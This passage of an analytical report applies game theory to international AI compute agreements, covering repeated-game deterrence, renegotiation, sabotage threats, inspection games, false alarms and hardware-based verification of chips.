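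A known end date also weakens the threat. In the last period nobody can punish a violation later, so both states race. Both foresee this, so in the period before it they have no future cooperation to protect, and they race then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* notes that the argument fails when there is no last period. Fearon considers the problem minor because it can disappear if the states are merely unsure when the last period will come. Plan A, which sets 2040 as the year development resumes, is more vulnerable to this problem than an open-ended pause.

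### Breakouts that nobody can punish

The formula assumes that the violator's rival remains strong enough to race. Fearon points out that this assumption often fails in civil wars. A faction that seizes power can weaken its opponents permanently, so the threat of retaliation cannot hold it to a power-sharing deal.

A breakout in AI could have the same effect. Let b be the probability that racing alone for one period gives a state permanent dominance. If it does, the state gets T in every later period. If it does not, both states race and the violator gets R. A state then complies when

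δ(1 − b) ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

Even a state that values the distant future as much as the present (δ = 1) complies only if b is at most (C − R)/(T − R), which is 1.5/2.2, or about 0.68.

| Discount factor δ | Highest b at which a state complies |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 68% |
| 0.9 | 65% |
| 0.7 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.32 | about 0% |

More patience cannot raise the limit above 68 percent, because a patient state gives as much weight to lasting dominance as to a lasting race. The limit falls as dominance becomes more attractive. If dominance were worth 10 per period instead of 3.2, even the most patient state would comply only when b was at most 17 percent. Whether any breakout could be this decisive is disputed.

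### Catastrophe as a form of impatience

A state that may not survive to the next period has less reason to care about it. Suppose that in each period a catastrophe ends the game with probability h, whatever the two states do. The condition for compliance stays the same, except that δ(1 − h) replaces δ. With δ = 0.9 and h = 0.1, a state behaves as if its discount factor were 0.81.

That is still far above 0.32, so this risk alone would not break the baseline agreement. The risk matters more when a breakout might be decisive. If b is 60 percent, compliance requires a discount factor of about 0.80, and a state with δ = 0.9 stops complying once h exceeds 12 percent.

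Only danger that remains under the agreement weakens the threat of ending cooperation. Danger from racing strengthens the threat, because it makes the race after a violation worse and leaves the violator less time to benefit from its lead.

### Racing and pacing behind a moving safety threshold

The payoffs in these games never change, but AI capabilities grow. Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model includes this growth. Each firm develops at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. The safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

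There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment, and its rate of arrival, the hazard λ (lambda), stays the same or rises as the gap widens. Pausing does not end the danger at once, because it lasts until the threshold catches up. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Before that, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate

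e^(αA − βB), with α greater than β.

If both firms advance, both earn more, so only the risk of disaster gives them a reason to slow down. In the simplest case, the hazard λ is constant above the threshold. Suppose both firms start at the threshold and have discount rate r. Per unit of current profit, keeping pace with the threshold forever is worth 1/[r − g(α − β)], and racing forever is worth 1/[r − (α − β) + λ]. The hazard adds to the discount rate, just as the risk of catastrophe lowered the discount factor earlier. Pacing is at least as good as racing for both firms when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

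Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing pattern, two equally advanced firms race up to the threshold and then advance with it. If they are moderately far above it, they pause until it catches up, and if they are very far above it, they race. When one firm is ahead, the other races to draw level, while the leader may race for a while before it slows down and lets its rival catch up. Which patterns are equilibria depends on the hazard:

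- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, only pacing is.

The lower cutoff is the growth in profit that both firms give up by pacing together. The upper cutoff is the growth that one firm gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. When the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective" hazard, the constant rate that would make racing worth as much as it is under the rising hazard.

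For example, suppose a year of racing adds 20 percent to a firm's own profit and takes 10 percent from its rival's (α = 0.2 and β = 0.1). The cutoffs, as yearly hazards, are:

| Speed of safety progress (g) | Only racing | Both | Only pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | below 8% | 8–16% | above 16% |
| 0.5 | below 5% | 5–10% | above 10% |
| 0.8 | below 2% | 2–4% | above 4% |

Faster safety progress favours pacing. It makes racing somewhat less dangerous, but it also lets firms grow faster while staying safe, and Fudenberg and Koh proved that the second effect is at least as strong. Patience also favours pacing when the hazard rises with distance, because the worst dangers of a race come late.

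In the middle region, the firms face a coordination problem. With g = 0.5, r = 0.15 and a hazard of 7 percent, pacing is worth 10 to each firm if both pace, and racing is worth 8.3 if both race, but neither firm can shift them from racing to pacing by slowing down alone.

If the results also hold for the United States and China, as Fudenberg and Koh think they might, the middle region could be very wide. Two states that care mainly about their relative position gain little when both advance, so β is close to α. With β = 0.19 and g = 0.5, the lower cutoff falls to 0.5 percent, so such states could sustain pacing even when the risk is very low. The upper cutoff stays at 10 percent, so they could also remain trapped in a race when the risk is near that level.

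Firms may also use strategies that depend on the whole history of the game. Fudenberg and Koh found that if the risk is low and firms discount the future heavily enough, every equilibrium that starts at the threshold is a permanent race. They also derived an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any date, which holds in every equilibrium if r exceeds α and g exceeds one half. A firm can always guarantee itself the payoff from racing, and it can often guarantee more by pausing, because its rival, which also wants to avoid a disaster, then decides how far the frontier advances. Repeating this argument raises the minimum payoff that each firm must receive, which rules out equilibria with too much danger.

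However, cooperation between the firms is not necessarily safe. In part of the middle region, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing above the threshold, and both prefer it to pacing. Governments that cared only about their own gains might likewise agree to share a risk instead of avoiding it.

The threat of a race can sustain pacing with more general profits too. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, firms can sustain it exactly when each prefers pacing together to racing together at every later level of capability. The temptation T plays no part here because each firm sees its rival's speed and responds at once. It returns when new capabilities stay hidden for a time L before deployment. In the example with g = 0.5 and r = 0.15, the formulas give the longest delay at which pacing survives:

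| Yearly hazard | Longest hidden period |
|---|---|
| 5% | none |
| 5.5% | 1.0 year |
| 6% | 2.1 years |
| 7% | 4.7 years |
| 9% | 14 years |
| 10% or more | any length |

Below 5 percent, no amount of openness is enough, but just above that threshold a year of secrecy can determine the outcome. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators watch their internal research.

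The long delays in the lower rows would be too optimistic for states that fear a decisive breakout, because a lead in this model brings more profit but never lets one firm disable the other. Both firms in the model also know exactly where the safety threshold is, which no government knows today.

### Would the victim carry out the threat?

A threat to end cooperation does not deter violations if the victim would prefer not to carry it out. Gan tests this by comparing restarting development with doing nothing while the violator races. In the baseline, the victim restarts because it recovers strategic control worth 1.2 and loses only 0.8 to development and extra risk.

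The victim can also make a new agreement. After a violation, both states would get 1.0 per period from racing and 2.5 from restraint, so if the violator proposes a return to restraint, the victim gains by accepting. But if states expect this, each can violate the agreement to get 3.2 once and then return to 2.5, and the threat no longer deters. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* explains that punishments that harm both sides may not be credible when the players are free to renegotiate.

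*Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) studies how players can sustain cooperation when they cannot use punishments that harm both of them. It generalises results for the prisoner's dilemma from *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (van Damme, 1989). Players can sustain cooperation by punishing the violator in a way that benefits the victim. For instance, the violator could restrain for one period while the victim races, after which both comply again. The victim gets a payoff of 3.2 during that period, so it has no wish to cancel the punishment.

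This works under two conditions. A state gains T − C by breaking the agreement and loses C − S during the penance that follows, so compliance requires

δ ≥ (T − C)/(C − S),

which is 0.7/1.9, or about 0.37. The violator must also accept the penance. By racing instead it would gain R − S, or 0.4, but postpone the return to cooperation, so it accepts if δ is at least 0.4/1.9, or 0.21. A discount factor of 0.37 therefore satisfies both conditions, only slightly more than the 0.32 that the grim trigger requires.

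*Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) shows that almost every repeated two-player game has an efficient equilibrium that survives a weak form of this test, provided the players are patient enough. *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) identifies a mistake in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs and repairs it with slightly stricter conditions. Scott Barrett applies a similar test to environmental treaties, which requires that the parties cannot jointly gain by calling off a punishment.

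In a compute agreement, penance could mean that the violator shuts its largest data centres while the victim catches up. This is harder to accept in practice than in the formula, because the violator might fear that the victim would gain a permanent lead, and the victim's racing would endanger everyone. A state that benefits from punishing violations also has a reason to allege them falsely.

Compensation avoids most of these problems. With δ = 0.9, a payment worth about 0.8 in the next period cancels the gain from a violation, while both states keep complying. The chip deposits that Patell and Guest suggest could guarantee such a payment.

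The pacing pattern of Fudenberg and Koh is also less vulnerable to renegotiation than a grim trigger, because neither firm has to carry out a permanent punishment that it would rather abandon. If one firm jumps ahead by a moderate amount, its rival races only until it has caught up, and then both can pace again.

### A long future makes terms harder to settle

Patience helps states keep an agreement, but it can also make them slower to reach one. Fearon models the choice of a limit as a war of attrition, in which each state prefers a different one of two possible deals and holds out in the hope that the other will concede.

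Let the benefits of cooperation be worth 1 per year. State 1 gets x from the deal it prefers and y from the other, and state 2 gets the rest. While they hold out, the states lose c1 and c2 per year. Unless one concedes at once, the average delay in years is

(x − y)/(r[1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)]),

where r is the yearly discount rate. If each state would get 70 percent of the benefits from its preferred deal and 30 percent from the other, the delays are:

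| Discount rate | Each loses 0.5 a year without a deal | Each loses 2 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 years | 0.9 years |
| 5% | 5 years | 1.7 years |
| 2% | 12.5 years | 4.3 years |

When states discount the future less, both hold out longer, because the better deal is worth more to them and waiting hurts them less. If both governments fear the race, they settle sooner, because having no deal is worse for them. When each is unsure how much delay hurts the other, the state that suffers less from delay holds out longer and tends to get its way. A government that fears AI therefore has a reason to hide its fear during negotiations, even though showing it might reassure its rival that it would comply.

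Fearon finds signs of such bargaining in the Cold War. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American arms production indefinitely and that the United States should not give up this advantage without getting enough in return. After satellites made it possible to check compliance, the main obstacles to the first agreement on strategic arms in 1972 were disagreements over which missiles to count and who would back down.

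The model allows only two deals, which makes a standoff more likely. If states can agree on a compromise between the two and know each other's position, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement. Fearon argues that long delays are still possible when states do not know each other's position, and calls the historical evidence preliminary.

Governments may also avoid serious bargaining because they expect cheating. Fearon predicts that states will make vague commitments, or not negotiate at all, when they think they could not enforce a real limit. Trump and Xi's promise that humans would take part in military decisions fits this prediction, although two governments at an early stage of serious talks might make the same promise.

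The length of a compute agreement thus involves a trade-off. States have less reason to fight over the terms of a short pause, since an unfavourable deal would soon end. But a state that violated a short pause would also lose less future cooperation.

### Sabotage as an alternative punishment

A victim could also try to stop a breakout before it succeeds. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a deterrence system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seems about to give its owner overwhelming power. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the proposal by arguing that such threats would arise in a race anyway, so states should make them orderly through clear warnings, gradual escalation and inspections.

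Sabotage could add to the threat of ending cooperation where that threat is weakest. Suppose a breakout had a 90 percent chance of giving a state permanent dominance, above the 68 percent limit. If sabotage stopped the breakout one time in four, and both states raced afterwards, the chance would fall to about 68 percent and a very patient state would comply. The threat of sabotage is also more credible than a promise to race forever, because a state that expects to be dominated has an immediate reason to act.

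Sabotage is a weaker deterrent when it is the only punishment. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having a rival sabotage it. In the baseline, a state that loses its project and returns to restraint loses only the extra 0.6 that racing takes from its payoff, which leaves it with 1.9. Sabotage would have to succeed at least 54 percent of the time to deter it. If the state could recover the 0.6 as well, sabotage would deter it only if success were certain.

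Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined state. Such a state must spend resources protecting its project, which slows it down, and its refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that sabotage would usually delay a project without stopping it. In tabletop exercises that its author observed, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but both continued more slowly. States would then need to threaten wider attacks, which would carry a greater risk of war. For a compute agreement, however, a delay may be enough if it gives the victim of a violation time to restart its own programme.

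The essay also argues that the plan is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but a state needs those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than the plan's supporters admit. MIRI recommends earlier, more easily observed limits on chip production or concentrations of computing power, similar to the limits in a compute agreement.

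Deterrence by sabotage also requires each side to stay vulnerable. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that a project's security would have to keep out terrorists and criminals but still let rival states see and disrupt the project. Each government would have a reason to strengthen its defences, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if a government succeeded, rivals could threaten it only with missile attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. That restraint also needs enforcement, since a state that secretly protected its project could threaten others without fearing them.

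Some researchers at RAND prefer to make states less vulnerable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Better protection for data centres would weaken the threat of sabotage. But if resilience also helped a state recover from a rival's breakout, it would make the threat to resume racing more effective. Lowering the chance that a breakout is decisive from 90 to 50 percent would bring that chance under the limit for any state with a discount factor of at least 0.64.

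## How much monitoring is needed to deter secret violations

A state can respond to another's breakout only if it finds out in time. Monitoring must therefore be good enough that cheating isn't worth the risk, but states will give up only so much for it. Gan models both limits in a game that shows when an agreement can satisfy them.

### Gan's agreement game

The game covers a single review date, at which the states make one round of decisions:

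1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, which is the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce if a state were cheating.
2. The laggard accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race and each gets R.
3. If it accepts, each state pays ηm in advance, where η (eta) is the price of one unit of monitoring.
4. Each state secretly chooses whether to comply or attempt a breakout.
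5. If only one state attempts a breakout, a finding may arrive at any moment. It is useful only within the response window of w months.
6. After a timely finding, the victim either restarts development, which gives both states R, or keeps waiting. If it waits, or if no finding arrives in time, the cheater gets T and the victim gets S.

A cheater escapes discovery for the whole window with probability e^(−mw). Leaving aside the cost of monitoring, which both states have already paid, it can expect

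e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R.

A state that complies gets C. Compliance is at least as good as cheating when

m ≥ (1/w) × ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

This is the least monitoring that deters. The most that a state will pay for follows from step 2. A state signs only if C − ηm is at least R, so

m ≤ (C − R)/η.

An agreement is possible if some level of monitoring satisfies both conditions for both states. The states prefer the lowest such level, because more monitoring would cost them money without changing either state's behaviour.

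In the baseline, T = 3.2, C = 2.5, R = 1.0, w = 12 and η = 27. The lower bound is ln(2.2/1.5)/12, or 0.032 findings a month, and the upper bound is 1.5/27, or 0.056. At the lower bound, monitoring reduces each state's payoff by 0.86 to 1.64, which is still better than racing. A cheater then has a 32 percent chance of being discovered within the window. This is enough to deter cheating because discovery lowers the cheater's payoff by 1.5, while undetected cheating raises it by only 0.7.

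Deterring a breakout is different from being able to stop one. At the lower bound, a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. If governments want to hold the chance of success to some lower level β, they need m to be at least ln(1/β)/w, which quickly becomes expensive:

| Chance that a breakout succeeds | Findings per month | Cost to each state |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.032 | 0.86 |
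| 51% | 0.056 | 1.50 |
| 25% | 0.116 | 3.12 |
| 10% | 0.192 | 5.18 |

The second row shows the most monitoring that either state would pay for. So at the baseline price, a breakout would be at least as likely to succeed as to fail under any agreement that both states would sign. For such an agreement to reduce the chance of success to 10 percent, the price of monitoring would have to fall from 27 to about 8.

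The 68 percent chance that cheating goes undiscovered matters most if the negotiators have misjudged a government. Suppose one state secretly values a successful breakout at 4.0 instead of 3.2. At this level of monitoring, it can expect about 3.0 from cheating and only 2.5 from complying, so it cheats and will probably succeed. Deterring it would take 0.058 findings a month, slightly more than the states are willing to pay for.

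How hard it is to reach 0.032 findings a month depends on where the violation takes place. At a declared data centre, random visits averaging one every 16 months would be about enough if inspectors noticed a violation half the time. Inspectors don't visit undeclared data centres, so intelligence services would have to find them.

Finding a violation also deters cheating only if the victim will respond, which requires R to be greater than S, as it is in the baseline. If p2 rose from 0.4 to 0.7, however, the game would become Chicken, with R at 0.1 and S at 0.6, and the victim would do better to wait. The cheater would then get 3.2 whether or not anyone discovered the violation, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. A 1989 US government assessment of the START treaty, which Gan cites, similarly distinguished between collecting information, judging whether a violation matters, and having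 countermeasures ready in time.

The game simplifies monitoring in several ways. It assumes that every finding is true and public, and that a state cannot call off a breakout once it has begun. A finding harms the cheater equally whenever it arrives within the window. If the cheater discounts the future or might not survive until the punishment, deterrence requires more monitoring than the formula gives. The price η covers only resources, although inspections can also expose military secrets. The window is fixed at each review date, but it shortens as the world's computing power grows.

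### Why inspectors and violators randomise

Findings in this game arrive at random at a steady rate, but real inspectors choose when and where to look, and a cheater tries to predict their choices. Game theorists study this contest using inspection games. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines these as models of an inspector who checks whether another party is keeping a legal obligation that it may want to violate. Dresher and Kuhn introduced them in the early 1960s with arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union in mind, according to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015).

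Suppose both states have the baseline payoffs, and state A can inspect state B. Each inspection lowers A's payoff by 0.1 and always reveals a violation. If A is sure that B will comply, it does not inspect. B then cheats, which leads A to inspect. B responds by complying, and A again has no reason to inspect. No predictable plan is therefore stable for either side. In the only equilibrium, A inspects with probability (T − C)/(T − R), or 32 percent, which leaves B indifferent between complying and cheating. B cheats with probability 0.1/(R − S), or 25 percent, which leaves A indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting.

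In this equilibrium, a harsher penalty lets A inspect less often but does not reduce cheating. How often B cheats depends only on A's inspection cost and the loss A avoids by discovering cheating early. If the inspection cost fell from 0.1 to 0.04, B would cheat 10 percent of the time.

If A can commit in advance to inspecting slightly more than 32 percent of the time, on secret dates, B always complies and A's expected payoff rises from 2.03 to 2.47. This is called "inspector leadership". The states in Gan's game have this advantage because they pay for monitoring before anyone decides whether to cheat, which is a reason for a real agreement to fund its inspectors years ahead.

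Inspectors also have to spread a limited number of visits over time. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves a game in which the other side can count the visits as they happen. Let there be n periods, k inspections and one planned violation, which is worth 1 to the violator if it succeeds and −b if an inspector discovers it. The violator's expected gain is

C(n − 1, k) / [C(n, 0)bᵏ + C(n, 1)bᵏ⁻¹ + … + C(n, k)],

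where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k periods out of n. Discovery costs a cheater about 2.1 times what success gains it in the baseline, so b = 2.1. Over twelve months the formula gives:

| Inspections in the year | Violator's expected gain | Chance of a visit in the first month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.39 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.05 | 30% |

At first, the inspector visits less often than if it spread its visits evenly (six visits in twelve months would mean visiting in 50 percent of months), because unused visits continue to deter violations. If the inspector can commit to this schedule, the other side complies until the inspections run out, and can then violate the agreement safely. A compute agreement with a fixed yearly quota of visits would have this weakness, but adding a small chance of an extra visit at any time would remove it.

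The best inspection schedule does not depend on how many violations the inspector has already missed, which is useful because an inspector usually cannot know that number. Von Stengel also allows the reward to vary between violations, so the last theft of nuclear material needed for a bomb can be worth more to the violator than the earlier ones. The last stage of assembling a secret computing cluster might also be worth more than the earlier stages.

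### What false alarms do to an agreement

Monitoring can also produce false alarms. A data centre may draw unusual amounts of power for an innocent reason, or a shipment of chips may go missing by accident. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as an extension of statistical testing, in which an inspector who lowers the standard of evidence catches more violations but also accuses more innocent parties.

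Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 how cooperation can survive such errors. In their model, firms in a cartel see only the market price, which may fall because a member has secretly increased its output or because demand is weak. Whenever the price falls far enough, the firms fight a price war for a fixed time and then cooperate again. In 1990, George Downs and David Rocke studied arms races with similar limits on what each side can observe.

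A compute agreement could follow the same rule. Suppose two states play the baseline game every year with a discount factor δ of 0.9. If one cheats, an alarm sounds with probability a, and if both comply, it still sounds with probability f. After an alarm both race for N years and then return to the agreement. Such a punishment costs each state

K = (C − R)(1 − δᴺ) / [1 − δ + δf(1 − δᴺ)],

and both comply when T − C ≤ δ(a − f)K. With a at 60 percent, the results are:

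| False alarms per year | Shortest punishment that deters | Share of years spent racing | Value of the agreement | Value if any alarm ends it for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 year | 0% | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 10% | 2 years | 17% | 22.8 | 17.9 |
| 30% | 4 years | 55% | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| 45% | none | – | – | – |

Permanent racing is worth 10 on the same scale. Without false alarms, the grim trigger does no harm because states never have to carry it out. With a 10 percent false alarm rate, it ends the agreement after ten years on average even though no state has cheated, and a two-year punishment is much better. When the false alarm rate is above about 37 percent, no punishment deters cheating, because a state that complies is nearly as likely to be punished as one that cheats.

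The rule is hard for governments to follow. Since both states comply in equilibrium, each can infer that any alarm is false, yet they must race anyway or the threat would no longer deter violations. Even a short race could end in catastrophe. A second check before responding would help. If states responded only when two independent tests both raised an alarm, the false alarm rate would fall from 10 to 1 percent and the detection rate from 60 to 36 percent. A two-year punishment would still deter violations, and the agreement would be worth 24.7. But the response window may be too short for a second test.

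Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, also leave false alarms out of their main model, which concerns a different drawback of monitoring. They expect that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but that a higher rate would make a deal harder to sustain.

### When inspection exposes a state to attack

States rarely agree to limit their arms, although building them is expensive and a deal could leave everyone better off. Coe and Vaynman argue that the usual explanation, fear of cheating, is incomplete because a state can always prove that it is complying by letting inspectors go everywhere. In their account, states refuse to do this because inspectors looking for forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack the country or outbuild it.

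In their model, state A watches state B, which could try to arm in secret. Each attempt costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ (lambda). Inspections detect a failed attempt with probability τ (tau), while a successful one reveals itself. A deal must pass two tests. Under the transparency requirement, B must have more to lose than to gain by arming:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]G ≥ δλ(N − P) − k.

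Here G is what the two states save by avoiding a conflict or an arms race, N is B's position once it has new arms, and P is its position if A punishes it. Under the security requirement, the inspections must not reveal so much that A would rather attack or arm than keep the deal:

1 + δW + δ[λN + (1 − λ)P₀] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

W is what A could get from a conflict by using what its inspectors have learned, and P₀ is B's position without a deal. The right side is the total available for the two states to divide. If A's temptation to attack and B's temptation to expel the inspectors and arm add up to more than that total, no division satisfies both states.

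For example, let δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.25 and N = 9. A conflict is worth 6 to A and 3 to B, and destroys 1 of the total of 10. Suppose that complete openness would shift some of the value of a conflict from B to A, and partial openness a proportionate share of it:

| Shift under complete openness | Detection rate needed to deter B | Highest rate that is safe for B | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
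| 0 | 25% | 100% | yes |
| 1 | 28% | 68% | yes |
| 2 | 32% | 34% | barely |
| 3 | 37% | 23% | no |

The required detection rate rises because A's advantage also leaves B with less to lose if caught. In the top row, where inspections reveal nothing useful for a war, Coe and Vaynman prove that some level of monitoring always supports a deal, however tempting it is to cheat. They ignore the monetary cost of inspections, which they consider small compared with the cost of arms or war. Gan includes that cost but leaves out the risk that inspections reveal something useful for a war. In Gan's baseline, monitoring uses up more than half of what each state gains from cooperating. A real agreement would face both the monetary cost and the security risk, so either model alone understates how hard it would be to reach.

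Coe and Vaynman compare the model with three periods of history. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard, so no one needed inspectors. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, and only inspections could have shown which they were making. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

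Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still blocked inspectors. It most stubbornly defended Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which hid the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to organise his overthrow, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

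In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. In the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, American negotiators proposed monitoring one production site with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type but hid the details of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership meanwhile concluded that its generals were protecting bureaucratic incompetence more than military power, and both sides signed the treaty. This case is better evidence for the theory than the other two because the weapon stayed the same while the perceived danger of inspection fell.

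The arms races in these settings account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but they are only a few cases, and Coe and Vaynman chose them. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) blame domestic and international politics more than technology for the limits of nuclear verification. Coe and Vaynman reply to similar arguments that the trade-off is what makes domestic politics difficult, because inspections strict enough to satisfy one country's hawks are unacceptable to the other country. The Soviet reassessment suggests that politics also affects how dangerous inspections seem.

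### How far verification of computing power eases the trade-off

The severity of the trade-off depends on how closely inspectors must look to detect a violation and which other secrets they would see. A large data centre, like a battleship, is big and slow to build. Determining what its chips are computing is more like telling an airliner from a bomber, because the same chips can serve ordinary customers or train a forbidden model. Rules on the number and location of chips should therefore be easier to verify safely than rules on training.

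The proposals differ in how much sensitive information they expose. Counting chips, as Plan A requires, reveals fairly little beyond a country's total capacity. Auditing training runs brings inspectors close to trade secrets and perhaps military work. The 16-chip limit in the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues is harder still to check, because a cluster just above it could be in almost any building, and a thorough search would be far more intrusive than visits to large data centres. Relying on intelligence services, as the draft does, avoids exposing secrets to inspectors but may miss small clusters.

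Panda warns that people working on AI often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert material from civilian programmes, while arms control treaties let rival states check limits on each other's weapons. The agency is a third party, and Coe and Vaynman see such monitors as one way to ease the trade-off, because they can limit their reports to whether a state complies. But both sides must trust the monitor, and the CIA's use of inspection teams in Iraq shows why they might not.

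Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that states can constrain the development of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. As one technical means of verification, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose fitting each AI chip with a second processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could certify, for example, that the chip had not been used in a training run above the limit, without revealing what the chip had computed. The user would always know what the processor was certifying and could refuse. The idea is similar to that of the missile sensor.

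Such a device would move part of the problem from data centres to chip factories, where each side would have to trust that the other had not built in a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest designing the device jointly, or using two processors, one from each bloc, that must agree. They also want representatives of both blocs in the factories and tests on a random sample of finished chips. If inspectors tested one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one compromised chip in a batch of 1,000 such chips, but only about a 10 percent chance in a batch of 100, and a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model.

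Because some chips could be made without the device, governments would need a register of chips and factories, and intelligence services would still have to search for secret stockpiles. Aarne and Petrie also hope the device could show that military AI systems are set up only for defence, but they count this among their most speculative ideas. Hardware guarantees could make inspections of declared data centres much less revealing, but would do little to make searches for undeclared ones safer.

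### Which kind of agreement gives the first defector the least advantage?

The same hardware could support two kinds of agreement. Under a verification-based agreement, chips report what they have done, and states respond to violations by other means. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips themselves block forbidden computations, and changing the rules requires cryptographic signatures from all or most member states. The ruleset-based agreement looks more secure because no government can decide to leave overnight.

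Aarne and Petrie nevertheless think that the first would probably be more stable. They compare the two with a simple model in which mutual restraint is worth 1, winning the race is worth V, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Let p be the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and q the probability that the first state to defect wins if it does not. The agreement is stable when

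V × (1 − p) × q < 1.

With V = 1.5 and p = 10 percent, q must be below 74 percent for the agreement to be stable. If V is 2, the limit falls to 56 percent. When p exceeds 1 − 1/V, or one third for V = 1.5, the agreement is stable even if the first defector is sure to win. The paper prints this threshold as 1/V, which is correct only when V = 2. Counting defeat as no better than catastrophe overstates the agreement's stability, since a state that expected to survive defeat would be more willing to defect.

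The limits on q determine how much monitoring is needed. Suppose that an undetected breakout always wins and a detected one leads to an even race. Keeping q below 74 percent then requires a 52 percent chance of timely detection, and keeping it below 56 percent requires 89 percent. Both are well above the 32 percent in Gan's baseline because a detected cheater still has an even chance of winning under these assumptions, so the risk of detection deters it less.

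Under a verification-based agreement, the victim can remove its own restrictions as soon as it detects a violation, which keeps q close to one half. Under a ruleset-based agreement, a state that has secretly found a way around the rules can race while its rivals' chips are still restricted, and it might refuse to sign any update that would lift those restrictions. If q were 55 percent under verification and 80 percent under rulesets, defection would be worth 0.74 and 1.08 respectively, so only the verification-based agreement would hold.

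Aarne and Petrie make an exception for cases where a few hours of forbidden computing could bring decisive power or do catastrophic damage. Even a quick response by the victim would then come too late, and rules built into the chips would be safer. The two authors did not find such cases plausible in 2025. The collapse of a verification-based agreement could also be more violent, since every state would hold large numbers of chips that it could immediately turn to forbidden work. That raises p, so each state has a stronger reason not to start a collapse, but a collapse would do more harm if it happened.

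The ranking of the two kinds depends on this reasoning about q, which no one has measured. It also applies only to a state that has already found a way around the rules. Without one, a state in a ruleset-based agreement would have to manufacture new chips before it could race, and its rivals would have time to notice. If ways around the rules are rare, the ruleset may prevent more breakouts than it makes worse. A government choosing between the two would need to know how likely a rival is to find a flaw that works on many chips at once, and nobody has yet built and attacked enough of these devices to estimate that.

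## How growth in computing power shortens the time to respond

A compute agreement can work when it begins and fail two years later even though neither side has broken it. During a pause, the states stop developing more capable AI, but factories keep making chips, so a state that breaks out later has more of them to use. It gains a lead faster, and its rival has less time to discover the breakout and respond. The monitoring game in the previous section takes this response window as given at each review date.

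### How long a laggard needs to catch up

Gan first considers a leader that halts while the laggard carries on. The laggard's own research adds a fixed amount, a, to its capability each month. It also learns from the leader, through what Gan calls diffusion, and this closes a fixed share, s, of the remaining gap each month (δ in the paper). If the gap is G when the leader halts, the laggard draws level after

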